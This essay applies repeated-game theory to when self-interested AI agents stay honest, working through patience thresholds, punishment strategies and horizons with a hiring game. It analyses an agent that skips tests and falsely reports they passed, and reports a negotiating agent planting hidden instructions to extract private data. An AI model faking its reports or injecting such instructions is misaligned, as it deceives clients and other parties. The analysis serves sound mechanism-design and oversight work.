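# When defection stops paying for AI agents with long horizons and memory

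## Repeated dealings and the question they raise about AI agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its best-known findings is that repeated dealings can discourage cheating. Two parties who meet once and cannot enforce a promise may each do best by breaking it. If they expect to meet again, a party that breaks a promise may lose future business, because the other can refuse to deal. When enough future business is at stake, that loss outweighs the gain from cheating. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that many game theorists turn to this explanation first when they ask why people cooperate more than the analysis of a single meeting predicts.

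The same reasoning may apply to AI agents, software that takes a goal from a user and then acts on its own over many steps. An agent that would lose more in future business than it would gain by cheating has a reason to be honest, even if it acts only to increase its own payoff. Whether this is true of a particular agent depends on the agent and its surroundings.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the standard model of this temptation at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, that is, to break the cooperative arrangement for immediate gain. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* tells it as a story of two construction firms bidding for city contracts. A high bid is the cooperative choice, because both firms keep good margins if both bid high. A low bid undercuts the rival.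 One firm's payoffs look like this, and the rival's are the mirror image:

| | Rival bids high | Rival bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm bids high | 3 | 0 |
| Firm bids low | 5 | 1 |

If the rival bids high, the firm earns 5 by bidding low and 3 by bidding high. If the rival bids low, the firm earns 1 by bidding low and nothing by bidding high. Bidding low is better in both cases, so the firm does not need to guess what its rival will do. The rival faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both bid low and earn 1 each, although both would have earned 3 by bidding high. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise to bid high does not change the payoffs.

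Ordinary trade also has this structure when no court will enforce the deal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article on contracts between people and AI systems, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use the same four payoffs for a sale. A buyer who takes the goods and keeps the money gets 5, and the unpaid seller gets 0. Because both sides expect this kind of cheating, they don't bargain, and they end up with a total of 2 units of value instead of the 6 an honest sale would have produced.

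### The hiring game

When a client hires an AI agent, the problem is one-sided because only the agent can gain by cheating. Suppose the client wants some software tested and must decide whether to hire the agent. If hired, the agent either runs the tests and reports what it found, or skips them and reports that everything passed.

| | Agent earns | Client earns |
|---|---|---|
| Client does not hire | 1 | 1 |
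| Client hires, agent is honest | 3 | 3 |
| Client hires, agent cheats | 5 | 0 |

We can solve the single-round game by starting with the agent's choice. Once hired, the agent earns 5 by cheating and 3 by being honest, so it cheats. The client can predict this. It would get 0 from hiring and 1 from not hiring, so it does not hire. The agent loses the job because it would be tempted to cheat, and each side ends up with 2 less than it would have earned from honest work.

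Economists call this a one-sided prisoner's dilemma. James (2001) uses letters for the payoffs in *The Trust Paradox*, a survey of economic work on trust. Both sides gain w when the trusted party keeps faith. If that party exploits the trust instead, it gains w + x and the other side loses y. Counting from the no-hire payoff of 1, the hiring game has w = 2, x = 2 and y = 1, but the bad outcome follows for any positive values. James sorts the proposed remedies into four groups: change what the players prefer, write a contract that a third party enforces, rely on an unwritten social contract, or repeat the dealings. Repetition, the remedy at issue here, leaves the payoffs of each round unchanged and needs no court.

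When an AI agent "earns" a payoff, the payoff is whatever its choices tend to bring about, which might be money for its operator, further tasks, computing power or a high score. The argument doesn't require the agent to be conscious. Salib and Goldstein make the same point about their own model, which requires only that an AI system's behaviour follow incentives. There is some evidence that it can. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of simulated small businesses, many of which went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose and how often, and many of the ways out available to them were harmful. This is a response to incentives, but only in a simulation, and it falls far short of the steady maximising that the theory assumes.

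### What changes when the game repeats

The stage game is the single interaction that the players repeat each round. In the running example, it is one decision to hire or not, followed by the agent's decision to do the work or fake it.

A history is the full list of what the players did in earlier rounds. For example, "hired and honest, hired and honest, hired and cheated" is one of the 27 possible histories of three rounds of the hiring game. Slantchev's (2004) lecture notes, *Game Theory*, give the usual definition, in which every player observes every past action. This assumption may not hold in practice, because a real client may have only the agent's report to go on.

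A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that following the rule would never produce. One strategy for the client is grim trigger, in which the client hires the agent until the first observed cheat and never hires it again.

The discount factor, δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff earned next round. It can be interpreted in two ways, the first of which is patience. If δ is 0.9, the 3 that the agent would earn next round is worth 2.7 to it today, and the 3 from the round after that is worth 2.43. An endless stream of 3s starting today is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is 30. An agent that nobody hires earns 1 each round instead, and that stream is worth 10.

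δ can also be read as the probability that the dealings continue. Suppose the agent does not mind waiting, but after each job there is a 90% chance of another round and a 10% chance that the dealings end for good. *Repeated Games* gives the average length as 1/(1 − δ), which is ten rounds here, so the honest agent can again expect 30 in total. The arithmetic is the same as for impatience, but even a perfectly patient agent has a low δ if its client is likely to leave. If the agent is impatient and the dealings might also end, δ is the discount for waiting multiplied by the probability of another round.

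An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If δ = 0.9 and the client plays grim trigger, always being honest is worth 30 to the agent. Cheating in the first round earns it 5, then 1 a round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so the agent has no reason to switch. The client has no reason to switch either, because it already gets 3 a round, the most the game offers it. Honest work in every round is therefore an equilibrium outcome here, although honest work could not be one if the game were played only once.

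Another equilibrium is one where the client never hires and the agent would always cheat if hired. Neither can gain by changing alone, so they keep getting 1 each. Repetition therefore makes honest dealing possible but doesn't guarantee it, and a family of results called the folk theorem shows how wide the range of possible outcomes is.

An equilibrium is subgame perfect if no player could gain by changing its strategy after any history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce. The pair of strategies just described fails this test. If the agent cheats once, grim trigger has the client refuse forever and earn 1 a round. But the agent's strategy is always to be honest, so the client would earn 3 a round by hiring it again. The client would do better to drop its threat, and an agent that foresaw this could cheat and expect to be hired again. Slantchev finds a similar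 flaw in a prisoner's dilemma strategy he calls naïve grim trigger, which reacts to the other player's defections but ignores the player's own. Changing the agent's strategy fixes the flaw in the hiring game. The agent is now honest until it first cheats, and then cheats whenever it is hired. After a cheat, the client earns 1 a round by refusing and would earn 0 by hiring. The threat is therefore believable, and at δ = 0.9 it is enough to keep the agent honest from the start.

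### Two reasons for being honest

An honest agent here means one that does what it promised and reports truthfully on it. The report matters as much as the work because it is often all the client sees. An agent that tries, fails and says so has not cheated, though it has let the client down.

An agent can be honest because honesty benefits it or because it is disposed to be honest. Economists usually assume the first reason, which lasts only as long as the benefit does. As James describes this assumption, people are honest only to the extent that honesty, or the appearance of it, benefits them more than dishonesty. A disposition to be honest does not depend on the payoffs. James cites a 1987 model by the economist Robert Frank in which an honest person refrains from cheating even when no one could detect or punish it. In Frank's model, this disposition sometimes serves a selfish person's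 interest, because others can partly recognise it and choose honest partners.

In the hiring game, the two kinds of agent behave differently only when nobody can ever check the result of a job or when the agent knows the job is its last. In those rounds, an agent that is honest because of incentives takes the 5, while one that is honest by disposition settles for the 3. A client who sees only the other rounds cannot tell which one it has hired, because both agents behave identically in them.

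James draws a paradox from this. Trusting someone means being vulnerable to them, but the right incentives remove that vulnerability, so it is odd to call what remains trust. Relying on incentives in this way has some appeal for a client of an AI agent, because they can work even when the agent's dispositions are unknown or bad, and nobody yet has a dependable way to determine those dispositions from the agent's inner workings. However, this protection depends on the incentive being present in every round that matters.

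Some current models can decide whether to be honest by reasoning explicitly about incentives. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes experiments in which self-interested agents built on language models took turns deciding whether to give something up for another agent's benefit. The game had no fixed end. When agents could not gossip, meaning send each other messages about how others had behaved, every reasoning model in the test consistently refused to give. One agent wrote that with no history and no way to build a reputation, "the optimal strategy" was to defect, which is the textbook answer. The result shows that the models can follow the logic of the game when cast as self-interested parties. It is weaker evidence about what they do in an ordinary job.

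### Why the question arises now

For most of its history this theory was about people, firms and states, but AI agents have now begun to do business too. In a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues treat them as market participants that search, negotiate and transact directly. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (July 2026) that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and processing purchases, the sort of business where the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly.

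In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's model Claude spent a week buying and selling the real belongings of 69 employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human intervened once trading had begun. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books for employees in six offices and found that the model an agent ran on affected its results more than its instructions did. Both were small, friendly markets among colleagues, so they are better evidence that agents can make deals than that they will keep cooperating with strangers over hundreds of rounds.

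Agents have been less friendly elsewhere. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as employment contracts and leases, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. In one, an agent planted hidden instructions in its messages to get the other side to disclose private information. According to the same report, Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent should pursue its user's interest and still reach a fair result, and has been weighing how suspicious agents should be of each other.

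AI agents that sell services are beginning to acquire stored records of their conduct. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) describe three pieces of infrastructure for these agents. A payment protocol called x402, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data or computation over the web. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, adds public registries of agents' identities and reputations. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator decides whether to release it. When an agent's name carries a rating, its past conduct can affect how much work it gets, and the whole argument depends on this link. Gatta and colleagues ask when the link is enough by itself to discipline an agent that can abandon its name and start again.

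Some proposals already rely on repeated dealings to discourage defection. *AgentCity* (2026), a scheme for governing economies of autonomous agents, pays an agent more as its reputation grows and excludes it if its reputation falls below a set minimum, to create "a strong selection pressure toward honest participation". Salib and Goldstein go further and suggest that a long run of small trades could keep humans and powerful AI systems at peace, provided nobody fixes the number of rounds in advance.

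There are reasons to be cautious about all such schemes. Conitzer and Oesterheld call repetition a rather brittle solution. They cite simulations of players on a social network, where a player who cheats one neighbour may lose the cooperation of others who hear about it. As conditions changed gradually, the number of players able to sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from all to none. Current models also depart from the theory in ways a designer might not expect. *CoopEval* (2026) found reputation significantly less effective than repetition at getting language models to cooperate, and *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that longer memories often made agents less forgiving and more defensive.

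Each condition needs checking for the agent at hand. An assessment can start with the agent's patience, or how high δ must be before 3 a round is worth more than a single 5. It also needs an estimate of the agent's real horizon, since clients leave and developers replace models, and of how likely others are to notice a cheat, and how soon. Someone has to choose how much of the history to keep and whom to show it to, and a bad record has to follow the agent if it comes back under another name. What a good record proves is uncertain, because an agent waiting for a bigger prize can build up the same one. The assessment should also cover the largest temptation the agent will meet, how well it could do if everyone refused to deal with it, and what else repeated dealings might sustain, because agents can use them to collude as well as to keep their word. Finally, the agent itself needs testing,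 and what repetition achieves should be compared with what enforceable terms would.

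## Work out how patient the agent must be

At δ = 0.9, the agent in the hiring game does better by staying honest, because honest work is worth 30 to it and cheating only 14. An agent with δ = 0.1 would cheat, because cheating is worth 5.1 to it and honest work only 3.3. The lowest δ at which honesty is the better choice is between these two values and can be calculated from the agent's three possible payoffs.

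### The threshold under grim trigger

Call the agent's payoff from cheating T (for temptation), its payoff from honest work R (for reward) and its payoff when nobody hires it P (for punishment). In the hiring game these are 5, 3 and 1. If the client plays grim trigger, an agent that is always honest earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats now earns T once and P in every later round. The stream of Ps starts one round late, so it is worth δP/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

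R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Moving the terms with δ to one side gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the hiring game, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. Cheating later instead of now doesn't change it, because after any number of honest rounds the agent faces the same choice and the same future. The client can't lower the threshold with another strategy either, because refusing forever is the worst it can do to the agent. Below 1/2, no client strategy will keep the agent honest in every round.

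The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* makes the same comparison in payoffs per round. With these numbers, a player who defects against grim trigger averages 5 − 4δ, while a player who cooperates averages 3. Defecting averages 4 when δ = 1/4, which is more than cooperating, but only 2 when δ = 3/4, which is less.

If δ is the chance of another round, a threshold of 1/2 means that another job must be at least as likely as not. The threshold depends on the payoffs. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates it for several games used to test AI agents. In one, a seller earns 3 a round from selling good products and 4 from passing off a bad one, after which the buyer boycotts the seller permanently and it earns nothing. The threshold there is 1/4, because cheating gains the seller 1 once but loses it 3 in every later round.

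The length of a round matters too. Suppose an agent's owner values income a year from now at 90% of income today. If the agent gets a job every week, its δ from one job to the next is about 0.998. If it gets one job every ten years, δ is about 0.35 and it should cheat, even though the owner is just as patient.

Only the agent's patience matters. A client that cares nothing about the future will still hire an honest agent and refuse a cheating one, because those are its best choices for the round. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are tempted to defect, so both have to be patient.

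### Shorter punishments and tit-for-tat

Grim trigger is hard on the client as well as the agent. One bad job costs the client 2 a round for the rest of time, and it might have misjudged the job in the first place. A milder client could refuse to hire for K rounds and then start again. Cheating gains the agent 2 today and loses it 2 in each of the next K rounds, so cheating fails to pay when

δ + δ² + ... + δᴷ ≥ 1.

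| Rounds of refusal (K) | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| Forever | 0.50 |

One round of refusal works here only if the agent doesn't discount at all, since it would lose 2 tomorrow for a gain of 2 today. With two rounds the condition is δ² + δ ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. Most of the benefit of refusing forever comes from the first few rounds. Slantchev gets the same numbers for a prisoner's dilemma with other payoffs, because the gain from defecting also equals the loss in each round of punishment. Where the gain is smaller than the loss, one round can be enough. The seller in the boycott game gains 1 by cheating and would lose 3 in a single round of boycott, so one round would deter it if δ is at least 1/3.

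The threat is believable only if the client also prefers to wait out the K rounds. It does if it expects the agent to cheat whenever hired early, and the agent gains by cheating then if the count of K rounds continues whatever the agent does.

Tit-for-tat is the best-known mild strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. The two construction firms from the prisoner's dilemma each earn 3 when both bid high. If one firm undercuts a rival that plays tit-for-tat, then goes back to bidding high, it earns 5 now and 0 in the next round, when the rival copies its low bid. After that, both firms earn 3 again. If the firm had kept bidding high, it would have earned 3 in both rounds. It therefore gains nothing by undercutting once if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

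The firm could also undercut in every second round, which gives the same threshold of 2/3, or undercut forever, which gives 1/2, as with grim trigger. Tit-for-tat must deter every option, so its threshold is the higher of the two, 2/3.

A single round of retaliation works for the firms but not for the client because the firms' retaliation does more damage. The punished firm has to bid high while its rival undercuts it, so it loses 3 in that round instead of 2. A client that refuses to hire only takes away the job.

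Tit-for-tat does poorly on subgame perfection, though. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating forever, and a patient player would rather forgive the defection. Slantchev checks every kind of history and finds that, with his payoffs, tit-for-tat by both players is subgame perfect only if δ is exactly 1/2. If the temptation payoff rises from 3 to 4, no δ works. No δ works for the construction firms' payoffs either, because deterring the first defection requires a δ of at least 2/3, but after both have defected, following tit-for-tat is best only if δ is at most 1/4.

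### The folk theorems

So far the aim has been honest work in every round. The folk theorems describe which other arrangements patient players could keep up. They got the name because game theorists knew the basic result before anyone had written it down formally.

The theorems are about average payoffs per round. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by mixing outcomes of the stage game. In the hiring game, two patient players each average about 2 per round if half the rounds have honest work and the other half have no hiring.

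*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gives the simplest version. If some feasible payoffs are better for every player than an equilibrium of the one-round game, then sufficiently patient players can get those payoffs on average in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof uses a general form of grim trigger. Everyone follows the agreed plan until someone deviates, and then everyone plays the one-round equilibrium forever. The threat is believable because no player can gain by departing from that equilibrium alone. Each player's patience threshold is its gain from the best single deviation divided by the difference between that deviation's payoff and its payoff in the one-round equilibrium. For the hiring game this is again 2/4.

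The theorem applies when the dealings have no known last round, every player knows the payoffs, and every player sees everything the others did. To reach some of the averages, the players may also need a public random signal, such as a coin toss they can all see.

Friedman's threat can be no worse for an offender than an equilibrium of the stage game, but the other players can sometimes punish it more harshly. At worst, they can hold it to its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff they can force on it when it sees what they are doing and responds as well as it can. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minimax payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

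In their proof, a deviation by either player triggers a fixed number of rounds in which each holds the other to its minimum payoff, after which both return to the agreed plan. If anyone deviates during the punishment, it starts again. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but short enough that enduring it and returning to the plan is still better than getting the minimum payoff forever. Such a length exists when δ is close enough to 1.

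With three or more players, the result needs another condition, which Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality. Roughly, it must be possible to change one player's average payoff without everyone else's changing with it. Each punisher can then receive a small bonus for having done its part. In their example of a game without this condition, all three players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers without rewarding the offender too. The players' minimum payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are.

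The stronger theorem adds nothing for the hiring game. The client can always get 1 by not hiring, the agent gets 1 if the client doesn't hire it, and neither can push the other below 1. Both also get 1 in the one-round equilibrium. The stronger theorem would matter if the client had a harsher sanction that also lowered its own payoff, such as suing the agent's operator.

### When the client would rather forgive

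A sanction that hurts the punisher brings back the question of whether anyone would carry it out. Fudenberg and Maskin write that "it must also be in the interest of the punishers to punish." Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein had earlier dealt with this by threatening to punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on. This works if the players don't discount the future at all, but Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which it breaks down when they do. The punisher in the example suffers more than the offender, so each successive punishment has to be harsher than the last, and lengthening it eventually stops helping because distant rounds count for so little. Their own scheme avoids this escalation by restarting the same short punishment phase whatever the offence.

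Sometimes the punisher's patience sets the threshold. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents* includes a game between a helper and a recipient, in which the helper punishes by withholding help. Withholding help earns the helper 1 a round. Giving in earns it 2 now and nothing afterwards, so it keeps withholding only if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2. That requires δ ≥ 1/2, which is the binding condition in the game.

Refusing to hire passes all of these tests, but subgame perfection checks only whether one party would back out alone, and the two could also back out together.

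Suppose the agent cheats once at δ = 0.9. Under their strategies, the client now stops hiring, which is worth 10 to each side, while going back to honest work would be worth 30 to each. The agent can therefore suggest forgetting the incident, and the client has good reason to agree. An agent that expects the client to agree will cheat, apologise and then cheat again.

Farrell and Maskin (1989) address this objection in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. Parties who believed they could sustain cooperation before the cheat have no obvious reason to stop believing it afterwards. Farrell and Maskin's minimum requirement, weak renegotiation-proofness, is that no continuation of an equilibrium is worse for both players than another continuation of the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails this in the hiring game because, after a cheat, both sides get 1 a round instead of 3.

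They also found a test for which payoffs patient players can still sustain. For each player, there must be a way to play the stage game that punishes that player for defecting and meets two conditions. The offender must get less than its normal payoff even if it makes its best response, and the other player must get at least its normal payoff, so it has no reason to call off the punishment.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation. If a construction firm undercuts its rival, it is punished by having to bid high while the rival bids low. During the punishment the offender gets 0, and could get at most 1 by refusing. The rival gets 5, more than it would get from cooperating, so it has no incentive to end the punishment early. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with showing that this works for the same values of δ as cooperation without renegotiation, which for these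 firms is 1/2 or higher.

In the hiring game, the client can get 3 in a round only by hiring the agent and receiving honest work, but an agent that has been hired can take 5 instead. Any punishment therefore leaves the client with less than 3 while it lasts. So the threshold of 1/2 for sustaining honest work at 3 each holds only if the client really won't reconsider the punishment. A client whose staff can lift a ban whenever they need a job done quickly may not meet that condition.

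One way to repair the arrangement is to make an agent that cheats pay the client 3 before the client will hire it again. If the agent works honestly in that round, it ends up with 0 and the client with 6. If it cheats again, it ends up with 2. The client now prefers punishing the agent to forgiving it, and the agent stays honest from δ = 2/3, the same as under tit-for-tat, because cheating again costs it 3 in the next round. A simpler repair is to have other agents available, since a client that can get the same work elsewhere loses nothing by refusing to hire the cheat, but this goes beyond the two-player setting that Farrell and Maskin analysed.

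Not everyone accepts that the past matters so little to people. Farrell and Maskin concede that if the parties ignored the past altogether, no threat would work and repetition could not support cooperation. They describe a rival approach by de Marzo in which a social norm supports the original agreement and either party can insist on returning to it. Renegotiation does much less damage under that assumption. An automatic ban in the client's hiring software might serve the same purpose if nobody can easily override it.

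### What the threshold leaves open

A folk theorem guarantees that an equilibrium with honest work exists, but not that the players will find it. Never hiring is still an equilibrium at δ = 0.99, as it is at δ = 0.1. Playing an equilibrium of the stage game in every round is always an equilibrium of the repeated game, because what a player does today then has no effect on what the others do tomorrow. Many other equilibria lie between honest work and no hiring, including some that favour one side.

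Slantchev finds it troubling that game theory offers no way to choose among the equilibria. Economists often assume the players will settle on an efficient equilibrium, where no one could do better without someone else doing worse. Experiments on people suggest this is too optimistic.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. In these experiments, pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma for money. In the repeated versions, a random draw after each round decides whether the pair plays again, with a probability that everybody knows. When the game ends, the subjects get new partners and start over, so they build up experience. The authors could then compare games in which δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium with games in which it was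 not:

| Share cooperating in the first round | Below the threshold | At or above it |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth | 17% | 53% |

The threshold clearly matters, especially once people have some experience. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), which reports an earlier experiment, found that when cooperation can't be an equilibrium, it falls to low levels as subjects gain experience. But above the threshold only about half of subjects cooperate on average, and the rate varies widely with the payoffs. At δ = 0.875, three sets of payoffs, all well past the threshold, produced cooperation rates from 30% to 86% in the seventh game.

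Part of the difference comes from how far δ exceeds the threshold. Among games past the threshold, a 0.1 increase in δ went with roughly 7 percentage points more cooperation in the seventh repeated game and 10 points more in the fifteenth. People also care about how much they lose if they cooperate and their partner doesn't, which the threshold formula leaves out.

Suppose one of the construction firms thinks its rival will either play grim trigger or bid low forever, and must choose between the same two strategies. At δ = 0.55, it should play grim trigger only if it thinks there is at least a 69% chance that the rival will too. At 0.6 the figure is 50%, at 0.75 it is 20% and at 0.9 it is 6%. Just above the threshold, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player should choose it only if it is already fairly sure that the other will too.

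Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when a 50% chance of meeting a cooperative partner is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. For the firms, this is true when δ is at least 0.6. In the pooled data, 56% of subjects cooperated in the seventh game when cooperation was risk-dominant, and 16% when it wasn't. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. Risk dominance didn't guarantee that most subjects would cooperate, and the high rates came from games where a small chance of meeting a cooperative partner was enough.

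The subjects used the strategies that the theory relies on. In 15 of the 17 treatments where researchers estimated subjects' strategies or asked for them, most were always defect, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat was common even though it is not subgame perfect.

In the hiring game, the client bears the risk of meeting a bad partner. A client that considers only the current job should hire when it thinks the agent is at least 1/3 likely to be honest. At δ = 0.9, a chance of about 5% would be enough, because an honest agent can do good work for years, while a cheat ruins only one job. This should make cooperation easier to start than in the prisoner's dilemma. The closest human evidence comes from trust games, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who may then exploit that trust. Dal Bó and Fréchette report an experiment by Engle-Warnick and Slonim in which experienced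 subjects trusted more, and were more trustworthy, when the game ended at random than when it had a fixed length.

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) made a similar comparison for the prisoner's dilemma and found that the prospect of future rounds reduced opportunism, closely matching the theory. Cooperation was about four times as common at δ = 0.75 as in single-round games. Earlier experiments had found weaker effects, which the survey attributes mainly to inexperience, because each subject had played only one repeated game per treatment. An AI agent that starts each job with no memory of the last might be similarly inexperienced, unless its training has taught it what experienced subjects learn by playing.

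Direct evidence on AI models is mixed. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* ran a game of giving and receiving help with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose, and the pattern was strongest among reasoning models. In *CoopEval*, the chance of another round made no real difference to how well repetition worked, and reputation worked better when that chance was lower, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The games were different, which may explain some of the disagreement. But raising δ from 0.4 to 0.9 won't make an agent honest if it ignores δ, so a calculated threshold is only useful for an agent whose behaviour has been shown to change with δ.

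## Estimate the agent's real horizon

The hiring game's threshold of 1/2 follows from three payoffs. The δ to compare with it is harder to estimate, because it depends on the client's plans, the developer's plans and whatever goals the agent picked up in training.

### Multiply patience by the chances of continuing

The effective discount factor is the agent's patience times the chance that the dealings continue times the chance that the same agent still bears the consequences. Suppose an agent does one software-testing job a month. It values next month's payoff at 0.99 of this month's, the client has a 95% chance of coming back, and there is a 90% chance that the developer won't have replaced the agent by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.85.

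This is well above 1/2. If the client plays grim trigger, honest work is worth about 19.5 to the agent and cheating straight away about 10.5. (Both figures leave out whatever the agent gets after the dealings end, on the assumption that cheating doesn't affect it.)

The 90% should be the chance that the agent is still there given that the client comes back. If this client only ever leaves in months when the developer replaces the model, the chance that neither happens is 0.90. Multiplying the separate estimates, 0.95 × 0.90, would count the client's departures twice.

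The product can't be larger than its smallest factor. If the operator renames the agent after nearly every job, so that it has only a 5% chance of bearing the consequences of the last one, the effective discount factor is at most 0.05, and the agent would cheat even if it were perfectly patient and its client perfectly loyal. It therefore makes sense to estimate the most doubtful factor first, because if it is very low, the others don't need estimating. Several mediocre factors can also make the product too low. Three factors of 0.8 give 0.51, which is just high enough, but three of 0.79 give 0.49, which isn't.

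More frequent jobs make the relationship more likely to last until the next job, and they also raise the agent's patience. If the risks in the example depend only on how much time passes, a δ of 0.85 for monthly jobs becomes 0.96 for weekly jobs and 0.14 for yearly ones. But some risks come with each job. For example, a client may drop one agent in twenty after every job, however close together the jobs are.

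### A known last round

Suppose the client and the agent agree on exactly ten jobs. In the tenth, the agent has no future business to lose, so it would take the 5, and the client therefore doesn't hire it. Nothing the agent does in the ninth job can change that, so it would cheat in the ninth as well, and the client doesn't hire it for that one either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier job, so each side ends up with 10 in total instead of the 30 that ten honest jobs would have earned. Patience doesn't help, because the argument works even at δ = 1.

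No longer requiring subgame perfection doesn't make cooperation possible either, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. Slantchev shows that when a repeated prisoner's dilemma has a known end, both players defect in every round of every equilibrium.

Backward induction has nowhere to start if the dealings last ten jobs only on average, because no job is certain to be the last.

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) makes the best-known case against taking backward induction as a prediction. In its example, a chain has shops in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop, and if one opens, the chain either accepts it or starts a price war. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market, so it's only worth fighting to deter competitors in the remaining towns. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain accepts the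 rival. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. By backward induction, then, all twenty competitors open shops and the chain never fights.

*The Chain Store Paradox* accepts this logic but argues that well-informed players can't be expected to follow it, and that explaining their behavior requires a theory of limited rationality. Another explanation is that the players are rational but competitors might be slightly unsure what type of chain they face.

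Economists still disagree about how to model a long but finite relationship. Rubinstein has argued that people treat even a short game with a known end as if it had no end. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, find this hard to believe of otherwise rational players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma twenty times. They add that a model with no end does little to explain why people play differently as the end approaches. An AI agent that can count the remaining jobs may well reason backwards from the last one, so it seems unwise to assume it won't.

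Backward induction depends on the last round having only one possible equilibrium outcome. If the stage game has several equilibria, some better for the players than others, the players can make the last round's outcome depend on what happened earlier. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough game with a known end can then have subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible payoffs above the players' guaranteed minimums.

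The hiring game doesn't qualify, because both sides get 1 in every equilibrium of a single round. But suppose the client and the agent could also run a joint project in any round, and each had to decide whether to prepare without knowing whether the other had. They earn 2 each if both prepare and 1 each if neither does, and one that prepares alone earns 0. Both preparing and neither preparing are equilibria. Over 100 rounds, they could do testing jobs in the first 97 and joint projects in the last three, with the client refusing both kinds of work if the agent has ever cheated. From round 97 on, an agent that doesn't discount future earnings gets 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 by staying honest and 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 by cheating. It would lose even more by cheating earlier. The agent can therefore have reason to stay honest on every testing job, even though both sides know which round is the last.

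Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains why this lowers average payoffs so little. The closing phase only has to be long enough to outweigh the gain from one defection, so its length stays fixed as the rest of the game gets longer. Smith also found that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs at the start. The threat of losing something at the end can make one player act in a way that changes the game for the others, which may give them something to lose too. A player this chain never reaches gets its one-round equilibrium payoff in every equilibrium, however long the game lasts.

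A game with no last round can unravel too. In an example by Benoît and Krishna, δ starts close to 1 and falls gradually towards 1/2. The players repeat a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and 5 to a player who defects alone. The formula from the previous section gives a threshold of 3/5. Since δ eventually falls below that and stays there, cooperation fails in the distant future and therefore in every earlier round, however patient the players are at first. If a lone defector gets only 4, the threshold is 1/2, and the players can cooperate because δ always stays above it. A model that becomes more likely to be replaced as it ages also has a falling δ, so the estimate should cover its later months as well as its current chance of surviving to the next job.

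### How far ahead a trained model's goals reach

The argument for honesty requires that an AI agent's goals extend beyond its current job. People often call an agent "long-horizon" when it can complete long tasks, but that is a measure of ability. An agent could work on a client's software for a whole day without giving any weight to whether the client hires it tomorrow, so its δ from one job to the next would be 0. A model that can only manage short tasks could, in principle, care about results years away.

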